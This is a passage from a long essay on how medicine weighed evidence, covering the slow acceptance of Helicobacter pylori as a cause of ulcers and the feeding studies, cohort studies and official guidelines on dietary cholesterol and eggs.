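Freedberg and Barron's study was small and inconclusive. A better one in the 1950s could probably have shown that the bacteria were there, but would have struggled to show that they did any harm. Atwood argues that the discovery had to wait for flexible endoscopes and for ways to grow bacteria that need unusual conditions. *H. pylori* grows best in air with only about 5% oxygen, and nobody grew any member of its family until 1968, when researchers cultured one from mice. Even in 1975, when Howard Steer and Duncan Colin-Jones reported bacteria alongside stomach ulcers, they could not culture them properly and, as Thagard notes,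 mistook them for a different species.

### John Lykoudis

Another way to test the idea was to give ulcer patients antibiotics. John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece, began doing this in 1958. Atwood retells the story from a chapter by Basil Rigas and Efstathios Papavassiliou, who are sympathetic to Lykoudis.

Lykoudis concluded that gastritis and ulcers came from an infection and developed a pill containing three antibiotics and vitamin A, apparently by trial and error. He patented it as Elgaco and eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. Greek regulators repeatedly refused to approve the pill, and drug companies weren't interested. In 1968 a disciplinary committee of the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas for distributing an unapproved medicine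 and advertising his method. He died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren began working together.

Rigas and Papavassiliou believe the treatment worked, and given what doctors now know about ulcers, it may well have. But Lykoudis's evidence was poor. The surviving notes don't record how each patient fared, so the case for the pill rests mainly on testimonials. In the 1978 cimetidine trial, 38% of the placebo group healed. At that rate, a useless pill given to 30,000 ulcer patients would have been followed by more than 11,000 recoveries. Lykoudis also claimed that Elgaco treated colitis. When regulators asked which organism he was killing, he suggested various known ones but couldn't make a strong case for any. Atwood compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, who promoted an unproven cancer treatment and, like Lykoudis, relied on chosen cases and said that all he wanted was a fair trial.

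Atwood thinks Lykoudis was probably treated unfairly, but argues that doctors ought to identify a microbe before they treat patients for it, because antibiotics can have serious side effects and different bacteria respond to different drugs. This is a good reason not to approve a pill like Elgaco, but a weaker reason not to test one, because a trial can show that a treatment works before anyone knows why. In 1967 Lykoudis asked the health minister for a hospital study in which eminent professors would give 50 patients Elgaco and 50 the usual treatment. He wrote that he could understand the refusal to approve his pill, but not the refusal to test it. Officials can't test every remedy with enthusiastic patients, but this study would have been cheap, and the disease was common.

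### From 1983 to the late 1990s

These dates come from Pollock, Thagard's *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997), and *History of Ulcer Diagnosis and Treatment*, a timeline by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1983 | Warren and Marshall announce the bacteria in *The Lancet* |
| May 1984 | Researchers in Worcester, England, report finding them too |
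| June 1984 | Marshall and Warren's full paper appears, along with three letters from other groups that support it |
| 1986 | The British journal *Gut* runs a leading article that leaves the cause of ulcers open |
| 1987–1988 | The first studies of relapse after treatment appear, including Marshall's trial |
| September 1989 | Treatment for the infection first appears in the *British National Formulary*, a guide for prescribers |
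| 1992–1993 | Trials in Houston and Austria show that ulcers rarely return once the infection has gone |
| February 1994 | The NIH panel recommends antibiotics for infected ulcer patients |
| March 1995 | The *British National Formulary* gives detailed lists of treatments |
| 1996 | The US Food and Drug Administration approves the first antibiotic for ulcers |
| 1997 | The CDC and its partners begin a national education campaign |

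Scientists quickly accepted that the bacteria existed. Microbiologists were the most receptive, since they had no stake in the acid theory and could look for the bacteria themselves. The Australian Gastroenterological Society turned down Marshall's submission to its 1983 meeting, although it accepted 59 of the 67 submissions it received. That September he presented the work at a Brussels conference on *Campylobacter* infections, and microbiologists from several countries went home and began finding the bacteria in their own patients. Thagard credits these microbiologists with making gastroenterologists take the idea seriously.

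The claim that the bacteria caused ulcers took longer to win acceptance. Thagard explains this with a theory of "explanatory coherence", in which people accept the set of beliefs that fits together best. A hypothesis gains support from the observations it explains and loses support when a rival explains them too. In 1983 the acid theory explained why cimetidine healed ulcers, most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and contamination could account for the few Warren had seen. By 1995 many researchers had seen the bacteria, and more than half a dozen studies had cured ulcers by eradicating them. Thagard built computer models of both situations, and the bacterial hypothesis was rejected in the 1983 model and accepted in the 1995 model.

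Thagard prefers this approach to Bayes' rule because nobody could assign the necessary probabilities without guessing. But someone also has to decide which beliefs go into the model and how they are connected, so its output is not independent evidence that the doctors reasoned well. The model is most useful for showing that someone could reasonably doubt the bacterial idea in 1983. Thagard reports that even gastroenterologists who found the idea interesting were annoyed when speakers pushed it hard before anyone had done the experiments.

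Some doctors changed their minds quickly. Kenneth McColl, a professor in Glasgow, was hostile to the idea when he heard it in 1985, but by 1987 he was promoting treatment. One general practitioner told Pollock that she first prescribed antibiotics for an ulcer in 1987. Her husband, a gastroenterologist, called the theory "complete rubbish" but changed his mind shortly afterwards.

Others wanted better trials. In August 1989 the American gastroenterologist Walter Peterson responded to Marshall's 1988 trial with a commentary titled "Antimicrobial treatment of duodenal ulcer? Hold off for now!" He objected to the small number of patients and wanted much more research before doctors used antibiotics widely. He later raised the doubt about bismuth's own effects that the Austrian trial settled. Sceptics like Peterson are useful because they identify a specific weakness, which someone can then design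 a study to remove.

By 1995 the remaining objections were weaker. John Graham argued that the bacterium might be an opportunist that accompanied ulcers without causing them, though the eradication trials had already made this hard to believe. He also argued that medical bodies should not recommend eradicating it until researchers had met Koch's postulates for ulcers.

### Whether the profession was too slow

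There is good evidence that some specialists were dismissive. Neale (2009) reports in *25 Years in Peptic Ulcers* that Marshall called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia" and complained that critics rejected his results "because they simply could not be true". Peterson, by then a good friend of Marshall's, said that Marshall had come across as a zealot. McColl told Pollock that a senior member of the British Society of Gastroenterology introduced one of his talks with very disparaging remarks.

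Accounts conflict over whether drug companies resisted the bacterial theory. Ulcer drugs were among the most profitable ever made, and a treatment that cleared the infection in a week or two threatened that income. McColl recalls that companies chose biased speakers for the meetings they arranged and kept people like him away. He also remembers that share prices fell after he presented his work at a press conference in 1990, and that the society's secretary then told him not to speak to the press again about the infection. But Thagard writes that the companies "mounted no resistance to the new theory". McColl's account is one person's memory, but it is specific and first-hand, while Thagard offers no evidence for his sweeping denial. Still, the companies weren't uniformly opposed, since Gist Brocades and Pfizer helped pay for Marshall's 1988 trial.

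Commercial interests could also have slowed research without anyone being hostile. The antibiotics were generic, so no company stood to earn much by proving they worked. When Peterson asked for larger trials, Marshall replied that the industry would not fund them and they would take three years anyway. Many early studies relied on money that researchers had redirected from other projects. The lack of funding probably mattered more than rude remarks at conferences, because the lack of trials was the best reason to doubt the theory.

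Atwood doubts that dogma or conflicts of interest explain much of the delay. In roughly the same period, researchers showed that bacteria cause Legionnaires' disease, Lyme disease and toxic shock syndrome, and that a virus causes AIDS, so the medical profession was clearly willing to accept new infectious causes. This is a fair reply to the claim that doctors were closed to new ideas in general. It applies less to ulcers because, unlike with the new diseases, specialists already had a theory, effective drugs and careers built on both.

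Overall, specialists seem to have accepted the bacterial cause at a reasonable pace. The 1984 study could not settle the question, and the NIH panel met just over five years after Marshall's first relapse trial and about a year after the Austrian one. Marshall was wrong both when he first expected quick acceptance and when he later decided that it would take a new generation of gastroenterologists.

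Experts could reasonably have recommended antibiotics before they accepted that bacteria caused ulcers. Ulcers can bleed or perforate, so a short course was probably worthwhile for infected patients whose ulcers kept coming back, even when the cause was uncertain. The *British National Formulary* first covered treatment for the infection only a month after Peterson told doctors to hold off. People looking at the same limited evidence were already reaching different conclusions about treatment.

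The longest delay came after the experts had agreed. According to the CDC, about 75% of US ulcer patients in 1995 were still taking mainly acid-lowering drugs, and only 5% received antibiotics. These figures probably understate the use of antibiotics somewhat. The CDC cites a study of visits to doctors, and a patient cured by antibiotics has little reason to come back, while one on acid-lowering drugs may return for years. But this bias can't explain such a large gap a year after the NIH recommendation. Thagard points out that busy doctors had little time to read journals, that the existing drugs made most patients feel better, and that the new treatment could mean 15 pills a day, with nausea and diarrhoea.

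Patients could sometimes speed up acceptance. McColl recalls that British patients learned about the treatment from newspapers and television and demanded it from their doctors. Few American patients knew enough to do the same. In 1995 nearly 90% of people with ulcers did not know that a bacterium could cause them, and about as many blamed stress or worry. According to CDC's *Knowledge About Causes of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1997), 72% of the general public were unaware of the link. Six years after the education campaign began, CDC (2003) put that figure at 75%.

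## Dietary cholesterol: what feeding experiments and cohort studies found

Arguments about whether eggs are bad for the heart often run together three different claims:

1. Eating cholesterol raises the level of cholesterol in the blood.
2. A high level of LDL cholesterol in the blood causes heart disease.
3. Eating cholesterol causes heart disease.

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry cholesterol through the blood. The evidence that too much LDL cholesterol causes heart disease is strong and doesn't depend on studies of food. Statins, for example, lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks in randomised trials. Doubts about dietary cholesterol are therefore no reason to doubt that LDL cholesterol is harmful, though people confuse the two. Barnard and Eakin, in *Yes, cholesterol matters*, write that patients began asking their doctors whether cholesterol mattered at all after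 a US advisory committee stopped worrying about dietary cholesterol in 2015.

If eating cholesterol raises LDL, and LDL causes heart disease, then eating cholesterol should cause some heart disease. The amount depends on how much LDL rises, which is less than most people would guess.

### How the body offsets what people eat

The body needs cholesterol for cell membranes, bile acids and some hormones, and makes most of its own. An adult produces about 12 mg a day per kilogram of body weight, or 840 mg for someone who weighs 70 kg. When a person eats more cholesterol, the body makes less and turns more of it into bile acids, which it excretes. The gut absorbs about 55% of the cholesterol in food on average, but this varies from 20% to 80% between people.

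Suppose two people each start eating an extra 500 mg of cholesterol a day, the amount in two or three eggs. A 100 kg man who absorbs 20% of it gets 100 mg. His body makes about 1,200 mg a day, so it can compensate by making a twelfth less. A 50 kg woman who absorbs 80% gets 400 mg, but her body makes only about 600 mg a day, so it would have to make two thirds less to compensate. The same eggs could raise her blood cholesterol noticeably without changing his.

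Blesso and Fernandez (2018), in *Dietary Cholesterol, Serum Lipids, and Heart Disease*, estimate that about two thirds of people respond only minimally to cholesterol in food. *The Impact of Egg Nutrient Composition and Its Consumption on Cholesterol Homeostasis* defines the others, called hyper-responders, as people whose total blood cholesterol rises by at least 0.06 mmol/L (about 2.3 mg/dL) for each extra 100 mg of cholesterol they eat per day. That is about the average response in feeding studies. The average describes few people well because it combines a majority who barely respond with a minority who respond a lot. According to *Egg Consumption and Human Cardio-Metabolic Health in People with and without Diabetes*, people with obesity and insulin resistance appear to absorb dietary cholesterol less efficiently than lean people do.

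### Rabbits

In the early twentieth century, the Russian pathologist Nikolai Anitschkow fed rabbits large amounts of cholesterol, and fatty deposits formed in their aortas. He proposed that high blood cholesterol causes atherosclerosis, the build-up of such deposits in the arteries. Kromhout points out in *Where the latest US dietary guidelines are heading* that the experiment did not give the same result in every species. Rabbits naturally eat plants, which contain almost no cholesterol, and their blood cholesterol rises sharply when they eat a lot of it. Dogs and rats on similar diets show little change, and some monkeys show a change only at the equivalent of 3,000 mg a day for a person.

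Anitschkow's rabbit experiments were good evidence for his correct conclusion that very high blood cholesterol can damage arteries, but they were poor evidence of how eating an egg affects a person. The size of the effect depends on how well a species compensates for cholesterol in its diet, so only experiments on people could measure it in humans.

### The feeding experiments of Keys and Hegsted

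In the 1950s and 1960s, Ancel Keys and Mark Hegsted led separate groups that controlled what volunteers ate and measured their blood cholesterol. As Kromhout describes, both groups found that, compared with carbohydrate, saturated fat raised blood cholesterol and polyunsaturated fat lowered it.

Keys's group reported its work on dietary cholesterol in *Serum cholesterol response to changes in the diet* (1965). Each experiment involved 22 healthy men on a metabolic ward, and intakes ranged from 50 to 1,450 mg a day while the rest of the diet stayed the same. The group added comparable experiments from four other institutions, which gave 19 sets of comparisons, and fitted this equation:

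change in blood cholesterol = 1.5 × (Z₂ − Z₁)

The change is in mg/dL. Z₁ and Z₂ are the square roots of the old and new cholesterol intake in milligrams per 1,000 kcal. The correlation between the equation's predictions and the average responses was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match.

In the late 1960s, the average American ate about 580 mg of cholesterol a day. Suppose a man who eats 2,500 kcal a day cuts his intake from 580 mg to 300 mg, the old official limit:

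- 580 mg is 232 mg per 1,000 kcal, and the square root of 232 is 15.23.
- 300 mg is 120 mg per 1,000 kcal, and the square root of 120 is 10.95.
- The predicted change is 1.5 × (10.95 − 15.23), a fall of about 6.4 mg/dL.

To compare this with the effect of fat, we need the full equation, which appears in part IV of *Serum cholesterol response to changes in the diet* (1965):

change in blood cholesterol = 1.35 × (2ΔS − ΔP) + 1.5ΔZ

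ΔS and ΔP are the changes in the percentage of calories that come from saturated and polyunsaturated fat. If the same man cut saturated fat from 16% to 8% of his calories and ate more starch instead, the equation predicts that his blood cholesterol would fall by 1.35 × 16, or about 22 mg/dL. If he replaced the saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, the predicted fall would be about 32 mg/dL. Nearly halving his cholesterol intake would lower his blood cholesterol about as much as cutting saturated fat by 2.4% of calories. The group noted that the equation fails when the amount of cocoa butter, a saturated fat, in a diet changes greatly.

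Because of the square root, each milligram affects blood cholesterol more when intake is low. Going from 300 mg to none would lower the man's cholesterol by a further 16 mg/dL, more than twice as much as the first cut. Barnard and Eakin think the best intake may well be zero, and this part of the curve gives them some support. But a diet with no cholesterol contains no meat, eggs or dairy fat, so most people who adopted one would also eat less saturated fat, and it would be hard to tell which change had helped.

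In 1965, before the American Heart Association adopted the 300 mg limit, Keys's group concluded that people should not completely ignore dietary cholesterol, but that "attention to this factor alone accomplishes little".

### Later estimates

Researchers have since pooled many more feeding experiments, and most of their estimates are close to Keys's. One exception is Hegsted's own reanalysis, *Serum-cholesterol response to dietary cholesterol* (1986), which treats the response as roughly linear at ordinary intakes. It predicts that serum cholesterol rises about 4 mg/dL for every extra 100 mg of cholesterol eaten per day on a 2,500 kcal diet, or 11 mg/dL for an increase from 300 to 580 mg. Hegsted also warned that similar changes in diet had produced very different results across studies, and that no equation could account for all of them.

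Hopkins (1992), in *Effects of dietary cholesterol on serum cholesterol*, suggested that part of the variation came from where people started. He used 27 studies in which a metabolic kitchen supplied all the food, and fitted an equation that includes both the cholesterol people already ate (x₀) and the amount the researchers added (x), in milligrams a day:

rise in mmol/L = 1.22 × e^(−0.00384x₀) × (1 − e^(−0.00136x))

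This gives a rise of about 5 mg/dL for someone who starts at 300 mg and adds 280 mg, and about 15 mg/dL for someone who starts at zero and adds the same amount. Two careful experiments could therefore feed people the same number of eggs and get results that differed threefold, just because one group had been eating more cholesterol beforehand. The fit was looser than Keys's, with a correlation of 0.62.

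Because metabolic wards are unlike ordinary life, *Plasma lipid and lipoprotein responses to dietary fat and cholesterol* pooled 224 studies of 8,143 people to see whether the results of the most tightly controlled experiments also held in less controlled ones. According to Barnard and Eakin, meta-analyses from 1992 and 1997 agree that dietary cholesterol raises blood cholesterol. Another meta-analysis, described in *Egg Consumption and Human Cardio-Metabolic Health*, found that total cholesterol rose by an average of 0.06 mmol/L for each extra 100 mg of dietary cholesterol a day. For the increase from 300 to 580 mg, that comes to 6.5 mg/dL, almost exactly Keys's figure.

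Estimates for saturated fat have changed more. Kromhout cites a meta-analysis of 60 controlled experiments in which replacing 1% of calories from carbohydrate with saturated fat raised LDL by 0.032 mmol/L. At that rate, cutting saturated fat by eight percentage points of calories would lower LDL by about 10 mg/dL. Keys's figure of 22 mg/dL was for total cholesterol, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but LDL makes up most of the change and the newer estimate is clearly lower. A large cut in saturated fat still lowers blood cholesterol more than a large cut in dietary cholesterol, though by a smaller margin than Keys's equation implies.

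Researchers also disagree about whether the rise in blood cholesterol does any harm. Blesso and Fernandez argue that when eggs raise people's LDL cholesterol, their HDL cholesterol (the kind linked to a lower risk of heart disease) usually rises too, so the ratio of LDL to HDL stays about the same. In *Eggs*, a review for the Nordic nutrition recommendations, Virtanen and Larsson (2024) concluded from reviews of randomised trials that eating more eggs may raise this ratio, although the response varies a lot. Even a constant ratio would be limited reassurance, because LDL causes heart disease, while Blesso and Fernandez's evidence for HDL is that people with more of it have less heart disease, which could be due to confounding.

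### The cohort studies

Feeding experiments last only weeks and measure blood cholesterol, which is a surrogate for heart disease. Researchers have relied on cohort studies to find out whether people who eat more cholesterol get more heart disease. Many of these studies record how many eggs people eat, because one egg contains about 200 mg of cholesterol and little saturated fat.

In 2019 Zhong and colleagues pooled data from six US cohorts, whose members were followed for a median of 17.5 years. The American College of Cardiology's *Dietary Cholesterol or Egg Consumption and CVD and Mortality* (2019) reports that each extra 300 mg of cholesterol a day was associated with a 17% higher risk of cardiovascular disease (heart disease and stroke), an absolute difference of 3.24 percentage points over the whole follow-up. In *Egg consumption and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2020), Drouin-Chartier,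 Chen and colleagues found no association between eggs and cardiovascular disease in three large cohorts of US nurses and other health professionals followed for up to 32 years.

Two other large studies also had differing results. *A review of research on the intersection between breast cancer and cardiovascular* disease summarises an analysis of older women in the Women's Health Initiative, in which those who ate the most cholesterol had a somewhat higher risk. Dehghan, Mente and colleagues (2020), in *Association of egg intake with blood lipids, cardiovascular disease, and mortality*, found no significant association among about 177,000 people in 50 countries. Most of these people were in the PURE study, whose results Physician's Weekly reports separately.

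The brackets in this table give 95% confidence intervals, the range of values reasonably compatible with each result.

| Cohorts | People | Comparison | Relative risk of cardiovascular disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six US cohorts (Zhong) | 29,615 | Each extra half egg a day | 1.06 (1.03–1.10) |
| Three US cohorts of health professionals (Drouin-Chartier) | 215,618 | Each extra egg a day | 0.98 (0.92–1.04) |
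| Women's Health Initiative | 96,831 | Highest fifth of cholesterol intake against lowest | 1.12 (1.03–1.21) |
| PURE, 21 countries | 146,011 | At least seven eggs a week against less than one | 0.96 (0.89–1.04), counting deaths from any cause as well |

Chance probably doesn't explain why Zhong and Drouin-Chartier disagree. Zhong's result for half an egg is equivalent to about 1.12 for a whole egg, with an interval of roughly 1.06 to 1.21, which doesn't overlap with Drouin-Chartier's.

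Confounding by other foods is a better explanation. Americans often eat eggs with bacon, sausages and white toast, and in Drouin-Chartier's cohorts the people who ate more eggs were also heavier and ate more red meat. After adjustment for age alone, people who ate at least one egg a day had a relative risk of 1.10 compared with people who ate less than one a month. Adjusting for smoking, weight, exercise and similar factors lowered it to 1.03, and adjusting for calories and accompanying foods lowered it to 0.93. The last figure is not significantly different from 1, but the steady drop shows how much of the original association came from other differences between these people. Drouin-Chartier and colleagues suggest that Zhong's team overestimated the risk because it didn't adjust for red meat and body weight at the same time.

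The American College of Cardiology was more impressed, calling Zhong's study "very rigorous" and emphasising that the association with dietary cholesterol was independent of total fat and diet quality. But according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Eggs and cholesterol back in the spotlight in new JAMA study*, the association was no longer significant after adjusting for eggs and red meat. This result is hard to interpret because eggs and meat supply about two thirds of the cholesterol Americans eat, so holding both constant leaves little cholesterol to study. The association could have disappeared even if cholesterol was the cause.

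In Zhong's study, people who ate more cholesterol were also more likely to die of causes other than cardiovascular disease, which LDL would not explain. *Egg and Dietary Cholesterol Intake and Risk of All-Cause, Cardiovascular, and Cancer Mortality*, a meta-analysis of 55 studies, found that each extra egg a day was associated with a 13% higher risk of dying from cancer but no difference in the risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. If eggs killed people by raising their LDL, we'd expect the reverse. The simplest explanation is that people who eat many eggs tend to have less healthy habits that researchers haven't fully measured.

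The Harvard school, whose researchers ran Drouin-Chartier's study, also criticised Zhong's team for measuring diet only once and then following people for up to 31 years. People change what they eat, especially after a doctor tells them they have high cholesterol. Drouin-Chartier's team asked about eggs every two to four years and averaged the answers. This is a better method, but it probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the relative risk was still 0.98 when the team reran its analysis using only the first questionnaire.

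Differences between populations matter too. Health professionals are more alike in education and income than the general public, which reduces confounding but makes the results harder to apply to everyone else. In China, eggs are part of many different dishes, and richer people can afford more of them. Eating eggs may therefore be a sign of a good income in rural China, whereas in the United States it may be a sign of a poor diet. *Associations of egg consumption with cardiovascular disease in a cohort study* (Qin, Lv and colleagues, 2018) reported that, among half a million Chinese adults, those who ate more eggs had less cardiovascular disease. Drouin-Chartier and colleagues are sceptical of this result because 57% of the daily egg eaters lived in cities, compared with 30% of those who rarely or never ate eggs.

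Pooling the studies narrows the range of estimates but doesn't settle the question. Drouin-Chartier and colleagues combined their results with those of earlier cohorts, covering 1.7 million people, and found a relative risk of 0.98 per daily egg (0.93–1.03). Virtanen and Larsson cite a 2022 meta-analysis of 41 studies that found 1.04 (1.00–1.08), and 1.08 among the US studies alone. These estimates differ by less than the likely error from confounding.

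The results also depend on what people eat instead of eggs. In Drouin-Chartier's statistical model, replacing a daily egg with a serving of processed red meat was associated with a 15% higher cardiovascular risk, while replacing it with fish, nuts or whole grains made no significant difference. This helps explain why studies of whether eggs are bad for people give such inconsistent answers.

Only about 1% of participants in Drouin-Chartier's study ate at least one egg a day, so it provides little evidence about people who eat three a day. The risk for people with type 2 diabetes is also uncertain. Their pooled relative risk was 1.25 for each additional egg a day (0.99–1.59), which might reflect a real danger, but short randomised trials in people with diabetes found no harmful effect on their risk factors.

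### The 2025 Adelaide trial

Cohort studies struggle to separate cholesterol from saturated fat because many foods contain both. A trial can separate them by design. In Adelaide, Hill, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Eggs do not raise blood cholesterol*, enrolled 61 adults without high LDL and asked each of them to follow three diets for five weeks each, in random order. This is a crossover trial, in which everyone tries every diet and so serves as their own comparison. Participants followed meal plans and got advice from a dietitian, but prepared their own food, and 48 of them completed all three diets. Carter (2025), in *Impact of dietary cholesterol from eggs and saturated fat on LDL cholesterol*, gives the results:

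| Diet | Cholesterol target | Saturated fat target | LDL afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eggs a day | 600 mg | 6% of calories | 103.6 mg/dL |
| No eggs | 300 mg | 12% | 107.7 mg/dL |
| One egg a week | 600 mg | 12% | 109.3 mg/dL |

The two-egg and one-egg diets had the same amount of cholesterol, but the two-egg diet had less saturated fat. LDL was significantly lower on the two-egg diet, by 5.7 mg/dL, so the trial is decent evidence that cutting saturated fat lowers LDL even when people eat a lot of cholesterol.

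Comparing the no-egg and one-egg diets isolates the effect of cholesterol, because both had the same saturated fat. LDL was 1.6 mg/dL higher on the one-egg diet, which had 300 mg more cholesterol a day, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported statistics imply that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 3 mg/dL to a rise of about 6. The older feeding studies would predict a rise of roughly 6 mg/dL, near the top of that range. This suggests that the effect may be smaller than those studies found, but the trial was too small to show that there is none.

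The trial also had no diet low in both cholesterol and saturated fat, so it can't answer the question many people have, which is what happens when someone who already eats little saturated fat adds two eggs a day. The University of South Australia (2025) nevertheless announced that its researchers had "shown definitively" that saturated fat was the real concern, and that eating two eggs a day within a diet low in saturated fat could reduce LDL. The reduction came from eating less saturated fat, and people could presumably get it without the eggs. Carter also reports that the two-egg diet increased the number of small LDL particles. These may be more harmful than large ones, so the increase could offset some of the benefit.

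The Egg Nutrition Center, part of the American Egg Board, paid for the trial. The researchers state that it had no role in the design, analysis or writing. Nestle (2025), in *Industry-funded study of the week*, is unconvinced, and adds that scientists have long known that saturated fat raises blood cholesterol more than dietary cholesterol does. The funding is a reason to examine the choice of diets closely, but not to doubt the measurements. The trial compared a low-fat diet that included eggs with a high-fat diet that did not, a comparison likely to favor eggs.

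A second 2025 trial came closer to the missing comparison. In *Effect of Daily Incorporation of Eggs in a Heart-Healthy Diet*, Njike, Ayettey and colleagues (2025) had 45 adults with high blood lipids follow a healthy diet for eight weeks with two eggs a day and eight weeks with none. LDL rose by 4.2 mg/dL more with the eggs. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that eggs did no harm. But the trial was too small to rule out a rise of 8 mg/dL, which is about what the older studies would predict for two eggs a day.

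### Small or absent?

In the feeding studies, eating cholesterol raised blood cholesterol slightly on average. An egg a day adds about 0.12 mmol/L to total cholesterol, of which about 0.1 is LDL. In statin trials, lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a fifth. If the LDL added by eggs changes risk to the same degree, an egg a day should raise it by 2% or 3%, or somewhat more over several decades. About 18% of the people in Zhong's study developed cardiovascular disease, so at that rate an egg a day would cause about one extra case per 200 people.

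No existing cohort study could reliably detect an effect that small. Even with 14,806 cases, Drouin-Chartier's confidence interval extended 6% on either side of the estimate, and confounding could easily shift the result by more than 3%. We should therefore expect cohort studies to find "no association" whether dietary cholesterol does a little harm or none. The studies are much better at ruling out a large effect, at least for healthy people who eat up to an egg a day.

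Hyper-responders have more reason to limit dietary cholesterol. Antoni (2023), in *Dietary saturated fat and cholesterol*, suggests that some people may need to eat less of both, although researchers are still looking for a simple test to identify them. For everyone else, the best estimate of how dietary cholesterol affects blood cholesterol has changed little since Keys's group published its equation in 1965.

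## Dietary cholesterol: how the official advice was set and withdrawn

The official advice on dietary cholesterol changed much more than the evidence did. In 1968 the American Heart Association told patients with high blood cholesterol to eat less than 300 mg of cholesterol a day and no more than three eggs a week. Federal guidelines later extended the 300 mg limit to everyone, then dropped it. Throughout, the best estimate of how much dietary cholesterol raises blood cholesterol stayed small.

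### Where 300 mg came from

Accounts differ on why the association chose 300 mg. *The development of a hypothesis*, whose author advises egg associations, says the only reason was that Americans were eating an average of 580 mg a day and 300 mg would be a large cut. *The Scientific Evidence and Approach Taken to Establish Guidelines for Cholesterol Intake* (Klein, 2006), a review funded by the American Egg Board, found that the association relied on several experiments in which a modified diet with less than 300 mg of cholesterol lowered blood cholesterol in most patients with high levels.

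These accounts are compatible. The experiments gave doctors a reason to recommend the whole diet. But an experiment with a diet that stays under 300 mg of cholesterol can't show that 300 is a better limit than 200 or 400. If other parts of the diet change too, it also can't show how much of the benefit came from eating less cholesterol.

In 1970 a commission under contract to the association extended the limit to the whole population, hoping to halve the average intake. Klein reports that three prevention trials encouraged the commission. People who changed their diets in these trials had fewer heart attacks and similar events, but not fewer deaths. They had also eaten less saturated fat and more polyunsaturated fat, which probably explains most of the benefit.

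The limit of three eggs a week was strict even compared with the 300 mg daily limit on cholesterol. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated at the time that an egg contained 274 mg, so three eggs a week came to about 117 mg a day. Better measurements later lowered the estimate to 213 mg per egg, so the same 300 mg limit allowed more eggs.

### The 1977 goals and their critics

In *Dietary Goals for the United States* (1977), the Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs recommended that Americans limit their dietary cholesterol to about 300 mg a day. The committee listed several unanswered questions, including how dietary cholesterol affects blood cholesterol and whether lowering blood cholesterol through diet prevents heart disease. It also accepted that saturated fat had a larger effect than dietary cholesterol.

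The committee argued for acting anyway because heart and blood vessel disease killed 850,000 Americans a year and cost the country more than $50 billion. The committee also thought the recommended diet could not harm the general public. Cutting cholesterol therefore seemed "the only prudent course of action".

This is a reasonable way to decide on advice if the sacrifice is small, because even a modest chance of a large benefit can then justify it. The committee worried that young children, women before menopause and the elderly would lose a cheap source of protein, vitamins and minerals, and suggested easing the limit for them, though it couldn't say by how much. This second edition, published in December 1977, toned down the earlier advice to eat fewer eggs and less meat, as Seelig (1978) noted in *Dietary goals for the United States*.

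Three senators on the committee, Charles Percy, Richard Schweiker and Edward Zorinsky, opposed setting any specific limit for the general public. They pointed out that Canada's health department had reversed its position that October, concluding that most people didn't need a diet low in cholesterol. A British government committee had reached a similar conclusion in 1974.

The committee replied that ten national and international panels recommended restricting cholesterol. But ten panels that read the same studies do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence, and panels borrow from one another. Klein found that when two United Nations agencies recommended a limit of 300 mg in 2003, they gave no reason for the number but cited an American Heart Association report that mentioned it.

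It's doubtful that there was a consensus to begin with. Mark Hegsted, who had led some of the feeding experiments, advised the Senate committee and strongly supported its dietary goals. But he recalls in his memoir, *Washington- Dietary Guidelines*, that most of the nutrition community opposed them, partly because they thought senators had no business giving scientific advice. In 1979 the members of an American Society of Clinical Nutrition panel disagreed so much that they resorted to scoring the evidence out of 100. The average score was 62 for dietary cholesterol as a cause of artery disease, 58 for saturated fat, and 73 for the two together, compared with 88 for alcohol as a cause of liver disease. The standard deviation for cholesterol was 20, so some members must have found the evidence fairly strong and others weak.

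Hegsted, by then at the USDA, treated an average above 50 as reasonable support. The first federal *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, in 1980, told people to avoid too much fat, saturated fat and cholesterol, and deliberately gave no numbers. That same year, the Food and Nutrition Board of the National Academy of Sciences found too little evidence to recommend that everyone eat less fat and cholesterol. Critics emphasized that one board member held a position with an egg industry body.

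Hegsted suspects that the academy's president filled the board with opponents of the goals. But he admits that he and a colleague had agreed to keep the board from evaluating the goals, because they knew what it would conclude. If both sides could predict the board's verdict from its membership, the verdict added little to what people already knew about the evidence.

### The egg industry's campaign

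As people ate fewer eggs, the egg industry set up a trade association with an official-sounding name, the National Commission on Egg Nutrition. Semler, in *Public Health or Industry Health?*, dates its advertising campaign to 1973. The advertisements claimed there was no scientific evidence that eating eggs increased the risk of heart disease. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, filed a complaint in 1974.

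An appeals court ordered a temporary injunction against the claim in *Federal Trade Commission v. National Commission on Egg Nutrition* (1975) and upheld most of the FTC's final order in *National Commission on Egg Nutrition v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978). The industry's expert witnesses had testified that the studies did not persuade them and so were not evidence. Judge Tone replied that a study remains evidence even if an expert finds it unconvincing. The court had to decide only whether competent scientists had produced studies suggesting that eggs might cause heart disease, not whether eggs did.

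The FTC also wanted any advertisement about eggs and heart disease to add that many medical experts believed eating more cholesterol might raise the risk. The court thought this would force the industry to argue its opponents' case, so it required that statement only when an advertisement described the state of the evidence. Otherwise the industry just had to disclose that experts disagreed and that it was giving its own side.

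Later research made eggs look much less dangerous than many critics had feared, but the industry's claim that there was no evidence was still false at the time.

The government was not consistent either. While the FTC pursued the egg industry, the USDA sponsored market research to help it grow. Semler concludes that the government put the industry's welfare ahead of public health, which seems too strong given that the FTC won its case. The FTC also kept watching egg advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (1994) proposed a settlement that would have required one company to label some of its cartons for a year with a notice that no studies showed its eggs affected blood cholesterol differently from other eggs.

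### Why the limit lasted

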